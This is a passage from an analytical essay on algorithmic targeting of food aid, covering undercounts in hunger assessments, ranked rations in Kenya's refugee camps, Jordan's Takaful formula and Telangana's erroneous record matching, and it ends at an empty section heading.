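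They then examined 1,849 assessments for which they had the underlying survey results. The working groups had counted 226.9 million people in phase 3 or worse, but the average of the survey indicators implied 293.1 million. On that measure, the official count missed more than one in five hungry people. Only about 6.5 per cent of the gap came from areas near the threshold.

Donors and analysts had mostly told the researchers that they suspected working groups of inflating their numbers to attract money. Baylis suggests in UC Santa Barbara's *Global measure underestimates the severity of food insecurity* that the groups fear this accusation, so they choose a lower number when in doubt. The undercount was indeed larger where the indicators disagreed more.

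The estimate of one in five is less certain than the bunching. It treats the average of the indicators as the truth, but a working group may have good reason to distrust one of them. Eating wild foods, for example, is ordinary in some places and a sign of desperation in others. Lentz and colleagues got similar results when they left out each indicator in turn. But the Food Security Portal's *Right‑Sizing Food Assistance* reports very low correlations between such indicators, even those that measure similar things, so their average is itself a rough benchmark.

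A model trained on these phases could reproduce the undercount while appearing accurate. Suppose 22 per cent of a district's people are in phase 3 or worse, but the working group records 19 per cent. If the model correctly predicts a crisis there, its prediction will count as a false alarm, and retraining will make it less likely to give the same warning again.

New survey data could help correct such errors, but they are becoming scarcer. Farming Portal's *Global food security monitoring goes dark* reports that household interviews fell from 1.1 million in 2024 to 800,000 in 2025. In March 2026, only two of 18 countries in West and Central Africa could support their assessments with newly collected data.

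### Forecasts that prevent the hunger they predict

A correct forecast can also look wrong because somebody acted on it. Hope Michelson, who worked with Lentz and Baylis, said of hunger assessments that "if they're correct and effective, they're always wrong". Suppose a model predicts crises in ten districts, and all ten would occur without help. An agency sends food to every district and prevents six of the crises. The model's record then shows four correct warnings and six false alarms. If the developers retrain it on these outcomes without recording the aid, it will underestimate the danger of failed rains.

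The same reasoning can excuse a bad model, because its developers can claim that aid prevented every crisis that was forecast but did not happen. To tell false alarms from prevented crises, they need records of where and when aid arrived, and how much. They could then compare districts that had similar forecasts but where aid came late or never came. This comparison is fair only if those districts did not differ in other ways, such as being harder to reach because of fighting.

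FEWS NET deals with part of the problem by marking areas that would probably be at least one phase worse without aid, and Busker and colleagues used these marks as an input. But the marks are analysts' judgments about what would happen without aid. FEWS NET's *Guidance Documents* also explain that its projections count expected aid as a source of food or income. If donors read a mild projection as a reason to cut that aid, hunger will be worse than projected.

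The problem will grow if agencies tie money directly to forecasts. In anticipatory action, donors approve funds in advance and release them automatically when warning signs appear. According to Anticipation Hub's *Building the evidence for anticipatory action*, two major reviews found measurable benefits for food security and livelihoods but a need for more rigorous evaluation. Machefer and colleagues put such funding at only 1 per cent of international humanitarian assistance in 2025, so most forecasts do not yet trigger aid automatically.

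### Cattle under the trees

FEWS NET once tried to track livestock in East Africa with satellite images and trained models. The satellites passed over at about noon, when cattle shelter under trees, so analysts found no cattle in the images. In *AI can boost, not replace, early warning systems that predict hunger crises*, Button (2026) uses this example to show why forecasts need people who know the place. Without that knowledge, a model might have indicated that the herds had died or moved away.

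In *Responsible use of artificial intelligence and machine learning for food security* (*Nature Food*, 2026), Anderson, Becker-Reshef and colleagues favour more use of AI where data are plentiful, as in crop mapping and climate forecasting, but warn against using it to forecast hunger without expert review. Data on hunger are sparse, new kinds of threat keep appearing, and parties to a conflict sometimes falsify information. According to WorldPop's *Experts call for “human-in-the-loop” AI to safeguard global food security*, the group also wants independent auditors to accredit the models.

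Their main example comes from East Africa in 2022. According to the University of Maryland, where Anderson works, some households had reached the most severe phase, but representative survey data did not show it. Analysts recognised that one of the standard hunger scales was failing, so they looked at household debt, livestock sales and the animals' condition. Anderson believes that without these indicators the crisis would have come to light much later.

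This is one case, and the group describing it includes FEWS NET staff, who have a stake in the matter. But the group also includes Machefer and Yanyan Liu, who lead work on two of the largest forecasting models, so the warning does not come only from people whose jobs the models might replace. The onset figures give the warning some support in crop-farming areas, where analysts clearly did better than the models, but not in herding areas, where they did no better.

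FEWS NET also plans to use AI to study causes. Button says it is using language models to search thousands of old reports for the connections analysts drew between events, markets and hunger. The network wants to turn these into causal graphs and a database of past assumptions, which could eventually guide analysts in the field. An analyst who expects a poor harvest to raise prices could then check how often colleagues had assumed the same, and whether prices rose.

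Such a graph would record what analysts believed, which may be wrong even when many reports repeat it. For example, a language model applied to official papers from Bengal in mid-1943 would have repeatedly extracted hoarding as the cause of the shortage. The graph would be most useful if FEWS NET compared each assumption with what happened next, including in places where the expected crisis never came.

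A graph also does not show how much a particular kind of aid would help. Cerdà-Bautista and colleagues tried to estimate this for cash aid in Somalia but reached no firm answer. Their national analysis had only 378 observations, each covering one district for a whole year, so they could not tell whether money arrived before or after malnutrition rose. Their substitute measure of cash aid also included credit, so it could count a loan as help even though families often borrow because they are short of food. In 2022, analysts in East Africa treated household debt as evidence of severe hunger.

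## Whether to rank households at all

Until August 2025, every registered refugee in Kenya's camps received the same ration, whatever their income. The World Food Programme (WFP) then began to rank households, giving the most food to those it judged most vulnerable and none to about three in ten residents. Some researchers who had worked in the camps argued that equal rations, even small ones, would have done less harm.

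### Four categories in Kenya's camps

About 740,000 refugees live in Dadaab, near the Somali border, and in Kakuma and the neighbouring Kalobeyei settlement in north-west Kenya. Kenyan law largely confines them to these areas, and few can get a work permit. According to the World Bank's *Building Evidence to Enhance the Welfare of Refugees and Host Communities* (2026), 6 per cent of camp refugees had a job or business in 2024.

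The new system, called differentiated assistance, has four categories. Category 1 (29 per cent of residents) is for the most vulnerable, such as households headed by children, elderly people or people with disabilities. Category 2 (40 per cent) is for households with little ability to meet their needs, Category 3 (16 per cent) for the partly self-reliant, and Category 4 (4 per cent) for the self-reliant. The remaining 11 per cent had no category because officials did not reach them.

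The World Bank reports that, to assign the categories, officials and aid agencies spent 18 months asking more than 6,000 residents how households that could meet their needs differed from those that could not. They then combined a house-to-house survey for Kenya's national social registry with business licences, employment records, dates of arrival and a list of shops that accepted WFP's cash aid. Neither the World Bank nor WFP mentions machine learning, and their descriptions suggest a set of criteria checked against records. But an algorithm trained on the same records would raise the same problems.

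The records had large gaps. For *Examining the Link between Aid, Integration, and Support for Refugees*, MacDonald (2025) interviewed 18 refugee leaders, who said that many people refused the survey or answered falsely because of a rumour that it would force Kenyan citizenship on them. WFP's country brief for May 2025 puts the number of people the survey registered at 828,331, but its June brief puts it at 510,885. In *The Ramifications of Aid Cuts on Refugee Lives*, Ikanda and Owiso (2026) report that Kenya's government admitted it lacked adequate economic data and promised a better database for a second phase.

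The leaders told MacDonald that some business owners were in Category 1, while some orphans and single mothers were in Categories 3 and 4. The Refugee Law Initiative's *Rethinking refugee differentiated assistance model* (2025) makes similar claims. Residents also filed more than 12,000 complaints. This evidence shows that many residents thought the ranking was wrong, but it doesn't give an error rate.

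The table gives rations as a share of the minimum food basket, which is worth about $20 per person a month. The last column is the average over all residents, using the category shares above and assuming that people without a category received nothing.

| Period | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2025 | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
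| May 2025 | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| June–July 2025 | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| August–September 2025 | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| October 2025 | 55% | 35% | 20% | 0 | 33% |
| December 2025 | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 37% |
| April 2026 | 80% | 60% | 20% | 0 | 50% |

The October figures are preliminary and come from MacDonald's later interviews, and the others come from WFP. Accounts of the low point in June differ. REACH (2025), a research group that surveys people in crises, gives about 28 per cent. Global Issues' *Kenya* (2025) had reported a warning in May that this level might be reached without new money. WFP's brief for February 2026 dates the last increase from February, but its plan revision of 2 April dates it from April. In both documents, the higher rations were to last until September.

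WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, August 2025* reports that the first ranked distribution reached 512,887 people, or 69 per cent of the camps' population, which left about 230,000 without a general ration. More than a third of those left out had no category, so nobody had judged them able to cope. If this group was no better off than its neighbours, about 60,000 of its members (78 per cent) belonged in Categories 1 and 2. The true number is probably lower, because some had left the camps.

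### What the ranking changed and what the funding cut changed

WFP gave two main reasons for the ranking. First, it had less money, and it argued that it should protect the people with the fewest other sources of food. The United States had provided about 70 per cent of the agency's funding in Kenya, according to Ikanda and Owiso, before it abruptly cut its aid in 2025. Second, Kenya's government and the aid agencies wanted refugees to depend less on aid, a reason that would have applied even without the cut. They had prepared the ranking throughout 2024, and WFP had planned to introduce it in May 2025, before rations reached their lowest level.

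The averages in the table help to separate the two effects. Between July and August, the average ration fell from 32 to 20 per cent of the basket. The amount of food WFP distributed in Kenya fell by a similar proportion, from 8,873 tonnes in June to 5,032 in August, and each of these distributions to refugees covered two months. If WFP had divided August's food equally, everyone would have received about 20 per cent of the basket. The ranking therefore doubled Category 1's ration, left Category 2's the same as it would have been, and left everyone else with nothing. This assumes that WFP would have distributed the same amount of food either way.

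Much of the suffering began before households were ranked. WFP distributed $3.15 million in cash in Kenya in May 2025 and none in June. In July, while rations were still equal, refugee leaders told MacDonald that shops were closing because customers had disappeared and debts had gone unpaid. *After Trump Officials Cut Food Aid to Kenya, Children Starved to Death* (Murphy, Barry-Jester and Otieno, 2025) links thousands of cases of child malnutrition in Kakuma, some of them fatal, to the loss of American funding.

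The protests had more to do with the ranking. Refugees demonstrated in the last two weeks of July, after learning their categories and before the first ranked distribution. Leaders said people were protesting against the ranking and a government plan to turn the camps into ordinary settlements. Many wanted equal shares even if the food ran out sooner.

Nobody can measure the ranking's effect on hunger precisely, because Dadaab, Kakuma and Kalobeyei all stopped giving equal rations in the same month and no similar camp kept them. Conditions seemed to improve by October, but by then WFP had more money and had restored some cash.

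### Neighbours, shopkeepers and ration cards

Bakewell, Bruni and Sterck made the case against ranking households in a 2025 article for The New Humanitarian. They argued that in Kakuma, wrongly cutting off a household could lead to deaths, while giving food to one that could manage without it did little harm, because nearly everyone was poor and better-off families shared with their neighbours. None of the refugees they interviewed, in any category, supported the new system. One mother of two told them, "Let everyone get the same, even if it's just a spoonful."

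These interviews are good evidence of how people coped and what they feared, but not of how common each experience was. The claim that nearly everyone was poor depends on the measure. In the World Bank's 2024 survey, 85 per cent of Kakuma's refugees were poor on an index that includes schooling, housing, work and nutrition, but 49 per cent lived on less than $2.15 a day, compared with 72 per cent in Kalobeyei. Households therefore differed in ways that a good ranking could have detected, although nearly all of them were still receiving aid at the time of the survey.

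Sharing weakens the effect of any ranking. Suppose every household puts a fixed part of its August ration into a common pot, which the whole camp divides equally.

| Part of ration shared | Category 1 | Category 2 | Everyone else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 20% | 0 |
| Half | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| All | 20% | 20% | 20% |

If people share everything, ranking households doesn't change what anyone eats, and assigning categories is a waste. But sharing also reduces the harm to a family that the agency wrongly leaves out. Bakewell and colleagues' argument therefore works only if households share a lot under equal rations and little under ranked ones. Their reasons for expecting this are that families had less to spare after the cuts, and that sharing could reveal a household's category and expose it to resentment or theft.

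Other accounts of food sharing in the camps are mixed. In September and October, leaders told MacDonald that people in Categories 1 and 2 were still feeding neighbours in Categories 3 and 4, which prevented immediate starvation but left the givers hungrier. Development and Cooperation's *Ending up in the last category means no food at all* describes Dominic Longolol, a Kenya Red Cross interpreter who had lost his job to budget cuts. His family was in Category 4 and lived on food from his mother, who was in Category 2. But residents also told the magazine that people who once pooled food now hesitated to share it.

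Ration cards also gave families access to credit. Aid arrived on a bank card or SIM card, which a family could leave with a shopkeeper as security for food bought on credit during the month. The World Bank found that 44 per cent of households in and around the camps bought food on credit in 2024, up from 32 per cent about two years earlier. When a family loses its aid, the card is no longer security for a loan. If a shopkeeper has lent $10 to each of 30 families and 9 of them lose their aid and cannot pay, she loses $90 of the $300 she needs for new stock. She then has less to lend to the other 21, including those in Category 1.

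The suspension of cash in June had already damaged this system for everyone. The ranking prolonged the damage for the families it excluded, but WFP resumed payments to Category 3 at the end of September, so the loss lasted longer for Category 4 and people without a category. The debt figures are hard to interpret. In February 2026, the average household owed 5,570 Kenyan shillings (about $43) in Dadaab and 2,177 in Kakuma (IMPACT Initiatives, 2026). IMPACT takes the difference as a sign that people in Dadaab relied more on borrowing, but it could also mean that Kakuma's shopkeepers had stopped lending.

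### Self-reliance that depended on aid

The records behind the categories described households at a time when everyone received aid. A shopkeeper told Bakewell and colleagues that WFP's cash had paid for about 90 per cent of what he sold. Officials used the list of shops that accepted this cash, among other sources, to identify households that could support themselves. But WFP stopped the cash in June, so by August a trader on that list might have had neither customers nor a ration. Longolol's job at the Red Cross had also depended on aid budgets.

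Officials needed to know the potential outcome Y(0), what each household would eat without aid when the whole camp was receiving much less, but their data came from a camp where aid was paying for most of the trade. More accurate records of shop ownership would not have corrected this mistake. Officials could have asked each trader how much of the shop's income came from aid and treated that part as lost.

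The plan also assumed that households in Categories 3 and 4 would receive help to earn a living. Leaders said no additional training or financial services had arrived by October. The WFP's *Kenya Annual Country Report 2025* describes a project, launched in November, to help 1,600 partly self-reliant households in Kakuma and Kalobeyei set up or expand food businesses. Assuming about five people per household, that is roughly one in six of the Category 3 households there. Even good businesses could struggle to find enough customers, because residents could not move freely to look for them elsewhere.

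### How aid reaches people who do not receive it

*General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (Egger, Haushofer and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect of aid on trade in another part of Kenya, Siaya County. It studied the same GiveDirectly grants that Haushofer and colleagues used to compare need with benefit. The researchers had also varied the share of villages that received grants, from one third in some areas to two thirds in others, so they could measure how money in one village affected people in neighboring ones.

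The grants amounted to more than 15 per cent of the local economy's yearly output. Households that received nothing also spent about 13 per cent more, mainly because they earned more from wages. Prices rose by only about 0.1 per cent on average. Adding up these effects, the researchers estimated a multiplier of about 2.5, meaning each dollar of grants raised local output by about $2.50. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that much of the benefit went to people who were not on the list.

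A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that people spend a share m of any money they receive on goods and services that local people provide. A grant of $1 then produces m dollars of local income in the first round, m² in the second and so on, for a total of

m + m² + m³ + … = m/(1 − m)

With m at 0.71, the total is about 2.5. If m is only 0.3 because shops bring in most of their goods from outside, the total is 0.43. Kakuma is probably closer to the second case than the Siaya villages are, because its food comes from far away and refugees may not farm beyond small gardens. The model also assumes that sellers can meet the extra demand. The researchers suggest that shops and mills in Siaya had spare capacity, so they could serve more customers without raising prices.

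Where supply cannot grow so easily, aid can harm the households that don't receive it. *Cash Transfers, Food Prices, and Nutrition Impacts on Ineligible Children* (Filmer, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) found that a targeted cash programme in the Philippines raised the prices of fresh, protein-rich foods such as eggs and fish. Prices rose most in villages where many households received the money, and stunting increased among young children whose families did not receive it. In Mexico, by contrast, *Indirect Effects of an Aid Program* (Angelucci and De Giorgi, 2009) found that ineligible families ate better after their neighbours began to receive cash, partly because they received more gifts and loans.

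Comparing recipients with their neighbours could mislead an agency, as in the sealed version of District B. In Siaya, both groups gained, so the comparison would have made the grants look much less useful than they were. In the Philippines, the harm to other children would have made the programme look better than it was.

The multiplier is a stronger argument against cutting aid than against ranking. If WFP has $1 million in cash to distribute, roughly the same amount will pass through Kakuma's shops whether it goes to everyone or to half the residents. Ranking affects trade mainly if the chosen families spend differently, or if other families lose what they used as security for loans. Replacing cash with sacks of food affects trade more, because the food bypasses the shops. In MacDonald's July survey, more people living near Kakuma also reported losing work from refugees, who no longer had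 the cash to pay for firewood, water or housekeeping.

### When better prediction is worth its cost

An agency that ranks households must decide how much to spend on accuracy. Selecting whole places instead is cheaper. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a mathematical model where people belong to units such as neighbourhoods, schools or hospitals. In this model, predicting each person's need does better than using each unit's average only when the units are fairly similar and the budget is large.

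The ten invented villages from the section on poverty maps show why, if we vary how their poor households are spread. About 320 of the 1,000 households are poor, and the budget covers 300 places. The agency can aid everyone in the three poorest villages, or it can give up 30 places to pay for a household survey and select households with a formula. About 65 per cent of the households the formula selects are poor.

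| Poor households per village | Poor reached by choosing villages | Poor reached by the formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 in three villages, about 7 in the others | 270 | 176 |
| 60 in three villages, 20 in the others | 180 | 176 |
| 32 in every village | 96 | 176 |

The size of the budget matters because the cost of the survey is fixed. With 100 places and the middle row's pattern of poverty, the agency could reach 60 poor households by choosing one village. If it paid for the survey instead, it would have 70 places left, and about 46 would go to poor households. In Kenya's camps, poverty on the World Bank's broad index ranges only from 84 to 87 per cent, so choosing between camps would achieve little. That favours ranking households over ranking camps, but it does not show that either is better than equal rations.

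In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare the benefits of improving prediction and adding programme places. They divide the gain from slightly more places by the gain from slightly better prediction. If this ratio is higher than the corresponding ratio of costs, the money should go to more places. They find that better prediction is most valuable when a programme can predict almost nothing or can already predict almost perfectly. Most programmes are in between.

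The pattern appears in a simple case where living standards and prediction errors both follow a bell curve. The programme has places for 20 per cent of people and is meant to reach the poorest 20 per cent. R² is the share of the variation in living standards that the formula explains.

| R² of the formula | Share of the poorest fifth reached |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.04 | 28% |
| 0.16 | 38% |
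| 0.36 | 50% |
| 0.64 | 65% |
| 0.81 | 75% |
| 1 | 100% |

In the table, raising R² from 0 to 0.04 adds 8 percentage points to the share of the poorest fifth that the programme reaches. Raising it from 0.36 to 0.64 is seven times as large an improvement but adds only 15 points. The programme could achieve almost the same gain with the old formula by increasing its places from 20 to 30 per cent of people, which would reach 64 per cent of the poorest fifth but require 50 per cent more money for payments. An R² of 0.64 may not be achievable, since even the proxy means test in Togo explained less than half of the variation in consumption.

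Whether a survey is worth its cost also depends on the size of each payment. Take the programme from the first section, which selects 180 poor households for its 300 places, so that 60 per cent of places go to the poor. It now has an extra $3,000. It can survey all 1,000 households again at $3 each, or it can pay more households from further down its list, of which about 40 per cent are poor. If C is the cost of the survey, b the payment per household, N the number of places and s the share of poor households among the next in line, the survey must raise the share of places that go to the poor by at least

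sC/(bN)

| Payment per household | Extra places for $3,000 | Extra poor households reached | Gain in accuracy needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | 60 | 24 | 8 points |
| $240 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.7 points |
| $1,000 | 3 | 1.2 | 0.4 points |

A new survey is therefore easy to justify before grants of $1,000 but hard to justify before a single payment of $50. The middle row shows the cost of a 20 per cent ration for a family of five over a year. At that level, a survey could easily be worth its price if families' circumstances stayed the same all year, but in Kakuma many families' circumstances changed within months.

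Both calculations assume that the programme can score everyone. In their 2026 paper on the design of allocation problems, Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues treat the number of households surveyed as a further choice. In Kenya's camps, this choice may have mattered more than the accuracy of the criteria. Finding and assessing the 11 per cent of residents without a category could have restored food to tens of thousands of people in August 2025, even if officials had judged the rest no more accurately.

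### Equal shares

Equal rations avoid many of these problems. An agency does not have to predict anything, and a family that loses its income keeps its ration without having to prove need. Equal rations also do not penalise work, as ranked rations can. At the April 2026 levels, a family of five loses food worth $60 a month if one member finds a job and officials move the family from Category 1 to Category 3. Officials also checked business licences, which gave traders a reason to stay unlicensed.

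The main objection to paying every household equally is that a small budget may leave each share too small to help those who need it most. Hanna and Olken argue that even inaccurate targeting can do more good than a universal payment, because it gives poor people much more per head. If the 1,000-household programme has $30,000, it can pay $100 to each of the 300 households its formula selects. Of those, 180 are poor, so poor households receive $18,000 in all. A universal payment would be $30 per household, and the 300 poor households would receive $9,000 in all. With the formula, however, 120 poor households receive nothing.

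The formula is better than equal shares if the families it misses can get by on what they earn, as most poor families in Indonesia and Peru can. But WFP reports that 82 per cent of refugee households in Kenya were fully dependent on aid in 2025. For a family with no other food, a small ration is worth far more than the same amount added to another family's larger ration. WFP gave no food to 31 per cent of residents in August. If both figures apply to the same households at the same time, at least 13 per cent of households depended entirely on aid and got no food from WFP. Evidence from ordinary poverty programmes is therefore a weaker objection to equal shares in the camps.

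Yet dividing August's food equally would also have halved the ration of a disabled widow with no relatives to share with her, from 40 to 20 per cent of the basket. Neither amount is enough to live on. An agency could reasonably have chosen equal shares because it distrusted its records, or ranked households because some clearly had nothing else. With more money, it can avoid much of this choice by giving everyone a basic ration and the most vulnerable extra.

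The figures below are rough estimates of what this would have cost in 2026, excluding transport and staff. They assume a basket worth $20 a month and a camp population of about 716,000, inferred from WFP's hunger figures for February.

| Plan | Average ration | Value of food and cash per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranked rations of 80, 60, 20 and 0 per cent | 50% | $87 million |
| The same amount in equal shares | 50% | $87 million |
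| 80 per cent for Category 1, 60 per cent for everyone else | 66% | $113 million |
| Full rations for everyone | 100% | $172 million |

Raising everyone to at least 60 per cent would thus have cost about $26 million more than the ranking. WFP's *Kenya Country Brief, May 2026* reported that the agency needed $266 million for all its work in the country that year and had received $144 million. The extra sum is small compared with that $122 million gap, but WFP would have had to find it while 3.3 million Kenyans outside the camps also needed help after failed rains.

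Universal provision is much harder to afford for a whole country. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2024 that low-income countries would need to spend a further 52 per cent of national income each year to guarantee everyone essential health care and basic income support. For a long time, governments there will have to choose whom to help, but they can choose broad groups, such as children or the elderly, without estimating each household's income.

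The amount of aid in Kenya's camps may again change faster than the ranking. Great Bend Post's *Wheat Scoop* (2026), from a Kansas wheat trade group, reports that a ship carrying 48,000 tonnes of American wheat and rice for refugees and Kenyans reached Mombasa that autumn. The old full ration included 8.1 kilograms of rice a month. If all the grain went to the camps, every resident, whatever their category, could receive that weight of grain each month for about eight months.

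## Who answers for a wrong exclusion

If an agency wrongly leaves a family off an aid list, what the family can do depends partly on whether it had a legal right to the aid. Sen left charity out of a person's entitlements because nobody can claim it in law, and much humanitarian aid is charity in this sense. If GiveDirectly's phone model in Malawi ranks a poor family as too wealthy, the family misses a gift that it had no legal right to claim.

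Indian law promises subsidised grain to about two thirds of the population, and Deccan Herald's *Supreme Court questions Telangana over cancelling 21 lakh ration cards* describes the ration as a statutory right. A family that loses its ration through a mistake is still entitled to the food but cannot get it until somebody enforces the law.

Many programmes fall between a gift and a right. In the first half of 2022, more than 400,000 Jordanian households applied for 120,000 places in the cash programme Takaful. Even a perfect ranking would have excluded at least 280,000 of them, including many below the poverty line. A household in that position can demand little more from the government than to be ranked by the same rule as everyone else.

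Whatever the legal basis of the aid, an agency that answers for its mistakes has to provide several things:

- Notice: the family learns that the agency has assessed it, and with what result.
- A reason: the family learns which facts and rules led to the result.
- An appeal: someone with the power to change the decision looks at it again.
- Correction: a family that wins gets its aid back, and the agency repairs the record or rule at fault.
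- Outside audit: independent people can test the whole system.
- A responsible body: one institution has to answer for the result, whoever built the software.

### Takaful and its 57 indicators

Takaful pays 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) draws on 70 interviews, 45 of them with aid applicants, and on letters and meetings with the National Aid Fund, the Jordanian agency that runs the program. The interviews show how some of Takaful's mistakes happen, but they cannot show how often it makes them.

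The fund first checks basic conditions, such as citizenship and income below the poverty line, against records from 37 government agencies. It then ranks the remaining households with a formula that combines 57 indicators, including family size, chronic illness, livestock and electricity use. A car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars disqualifies a family, while an older car only lowers the family's chances.

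The application form could also distort the ranking. Applicants must declare an income of at least about 80 per cent of their expenses, a rule the fund introduced because many people had reported high expenses and no income. If the declared income is higher than the formula's estimate, the fund uses the declared figure. Suppose a man earns 150 dinars a month and spends 300, covering the gap with loans and help from relatives. The formula estimates his income at 200 dinars, but to report his expenses honestly he has to declare an income of 240, and the fund then ranks him as if he earned that much. Ten applicants told Human Rights Watch that they had raised their income or lowered their expenses on the form to get it accepted.

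The formula also counts only the Jordanian members of a household. Jordanian women can rarely pass on their citizenship, so the formula treats a woman with a Syrian husband and three children as living alone. She is less likely to qualify, and if she does, she gets the minimum payment. An appeal is little use to her because the fund has correctly applied a faulty rule.

The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. It had assigned 107 employees to Takaful, which works out to about 930 appeals each. The fund said it had answered 98 per cent of grievances, but the figures do not show how many appeals succeeded. When a widow whom the report calls Fatima appealed online, the fund confirmed its decision without telling her why. In a 2020 survey by the fund and UNICEF, 75 per cent of applicants did not know they could complain about registration.

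The fund refused to release the full list of indicators or their weights, which it said were for internal use and "constantly changing". The World Bank, which finances Takaful, replied that the programme was among the most redistributive and cost-effective in Jordan. According to the Jordanian government, a simulation by Bank staff found that the formula approximated households' poverty well. That may be true on average, but the formula could still misjudge many households, and outsiders cannot check the finding without the weights. The Bank said it expected to publish a new evaluation of the formula in July 2023.

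Other organisations described their roles narrowly. UNICEF said that Jordan's government fully owned and ran the programme, and WFP said it had no direct role in the algorithm, though it had helped set up payments and the complaints system. Jordanians at least know which body is responsible. The National Aid Fund met Human Rights Watch twice and defended its rules, doing more to explain itself than the software supplier for the Indian state of Telangana.

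### The wrong Syed Ali

Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad, Telangana, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms with 12 relatives. In 2021 officials refused her a food card because her family supposedly owned a car. Software called Samagra Vedika had wrongly matched her husband Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, to a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India's Telangana* (2024). Her old card had let the couple buy up to 12 kilograms of rice at 1 rupee a kilogram, when the market price was about 40.

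Samagra Vedika links records about the same person across as many as 30 government databases. These records often spell the person's name differently and share no identity number. Amnesty International (2024) describes the usual method for linking them, called entity resolution. The software first sorts records into groups that might match, so that it doesn't have to compare every record with every other. It then compares pairs by name, address, date of birth and similar details, gives each pair a similarity score, and treats pairs that score above a chosen threshold as the same person.

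A hypothetical example shows the threshold's effects. Of 1,000 families with food cards, 100 own a car and should lose their cards under the state's rules.

| Similarity required for a match | Car owners found | Other families wrongly tagged | Cards cancelled | Share of cancellations that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 95 | 90 | 185 | 49% |
| Medium | 85 | 20 | 105 | 19% |
| High | 65 | 5 | 70 | 7% |

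The low threshold saves the most money, because a cancelled card saves the same amount whether or not the family had a car. Amnesty International warns that governments must find enough fraud to justify the cost of such systems, which could push them towards a low threshold. The table also shows how a state can quote a reassuring error rate. With the medium threshold, the software wrongly tags only 2 per cent of all families, but 19 per cent of the families that lose their cards should have kept them. Telangana's government has said it attaches a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 per cent of cases.

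From 2014 to 2019, Telangana cancelled 1.86 million food cards and rejected 142,086 new applications without notice. The food programme began using the Samagra Vedika software only in 2016, so the software cannot have caused all of these exclusions. The activist S. Q. Masood challenged the cancellations in court, and in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India ordered the state to verify in the field every card cancelled under central government directives of 2016 (*S Q Masood versus State of Telangana & Ors*, 2022). The order describes a complaint about 1.9 million cards cancelled without a hearing and does not mention an algorithm. *You Cannot Cancel Before Verification* (Chowdhury, 2022) takes its title from the judges' remarks to the state, and that principle applies to a clerk as much as to software.

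By July 2022, 491,899 people had applied for a recheck. Officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and approved 15,471, or 7.5 per cent. Pulitzer Center takes this to mean that at least 7.5 per cent of the cards were wrongly rejected, but the true share could be lower, because people with a strong case were probably more likely to apply. It could also be higher, because the state was reviewing its own decisions and may have upheld some bad ones. About 37,000 cards were wrongly cancelled if the rate held only for those who applied, and about 143,000 if it held for all 1.9 million cancelled cards.

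Officials could overrule the software, but the procedure discouraged it. They had to check its result before deciding, and only those who disagreed with it had to supply reasons and evidence. With help from Masood's organisation, Bee traced the car to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then refused her again, saying her family's income was too high. The investigation found that this was also untrue.

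Even after Telangana's High Court found two women eligible in November 2023, they had to wait until the state next issued cards to get their food back, according to The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead*. One of them, Maher Bee, had applied in 2018.

Nobody outside the government and its supplier, Posidex Technologies, has been able to test the software. The state refused to give journalists the source code, saying the company had "rights over" it. India's information law allows officials to release trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty International found that they had not considered this. Amnesty spent a year preparing a test. It planned to buy access to EntityMatch, the commercial product underlying Samagra Vedika, and submit records of invented people to see which ones the software matched, but the price was too high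 and the test never took place.

Telangana's voters replaced the ruling party in late 2023, but the new government used the same software to issue new food cards. In South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards*, an official said the system's efficiency had improved from an earlier 84 per cent. South First's *Rights organisations want Telangana to drop 'illegal' unified card plan* (2026) reports that in July 2026 two campaign groups were still asking the state to audit the system and restore aid to people it had wrongly excluded. By then the chief minister had ordered a single welfare card, with AI profiling meant to remove the "human interface" from welfare. Other Indian states have built similar databases. Rebelo's *How to hold algorithms accountable in India* (2025) describes one in Haryana that marked living people as dead.

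### What complaint figures leave out

Telangana is unusual in having a public count of reversed decisions, and it has one because a court intervened. In Kenya's camps, residents filed more than 12,000 complaints about their categories, but there is no published figure for how many of those complaints were decided or upheld. About 230,000 people, or some 46,000 households of five, received no general ration in August 2025. Even if each complaint came from a different household in this group, roughly three quarters of the households did not complain.

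There are no published figures on appeals for Togo's phone-based programme. The model scored every mobile subscriber in the country, so many people had a score without knowing it. An appeal would not have helped a poor farmer outside the 100 cantons that the government selected by satellite, because correcting her own record would not have moved her canton up the list. Similarly, FEWS NET's analysts review their hunger forecasts, but a family in a district they wrongly rated as safe has no individual decision to challenge.

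Complaint counts can make a programme look much more accurate than it is. Suppose a programme wrongly excludes 10,000 families. A quarter of them know they can complain, half of those do, and officials uphold a third of the complaints. The programme will record 1,250 complaints from these families and about 417 mistakes, roughly 4 per cent of its wrongful exclusions. If it then advertises its helpline, recorded mistakes will rise even though its accuracy has not changed.

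Inclusion errors are much easier to find than exclusion errors, because an auditor can visit the people on the recipient list. People who never applied are on no list, and agencies that run surveys after a distribution mostly interview recipients. Governments also have more reason to look for undeserving recipients, since removing them saves money and adding wrongly excluded families costs money.

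A programme can measure its wrong rejections fairly cheaply by visiting a random sample of the households it turned down. At $4 a visit, the median cost of a proxy means test, 1,000 visits would cost $4,000. If 80 of those households qualified, the programme could estimate that roughly 6 to 10 per cent of its rejections were wrong. It would need to sample from the whole population to find people who never applied.

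### Newspapers and elections

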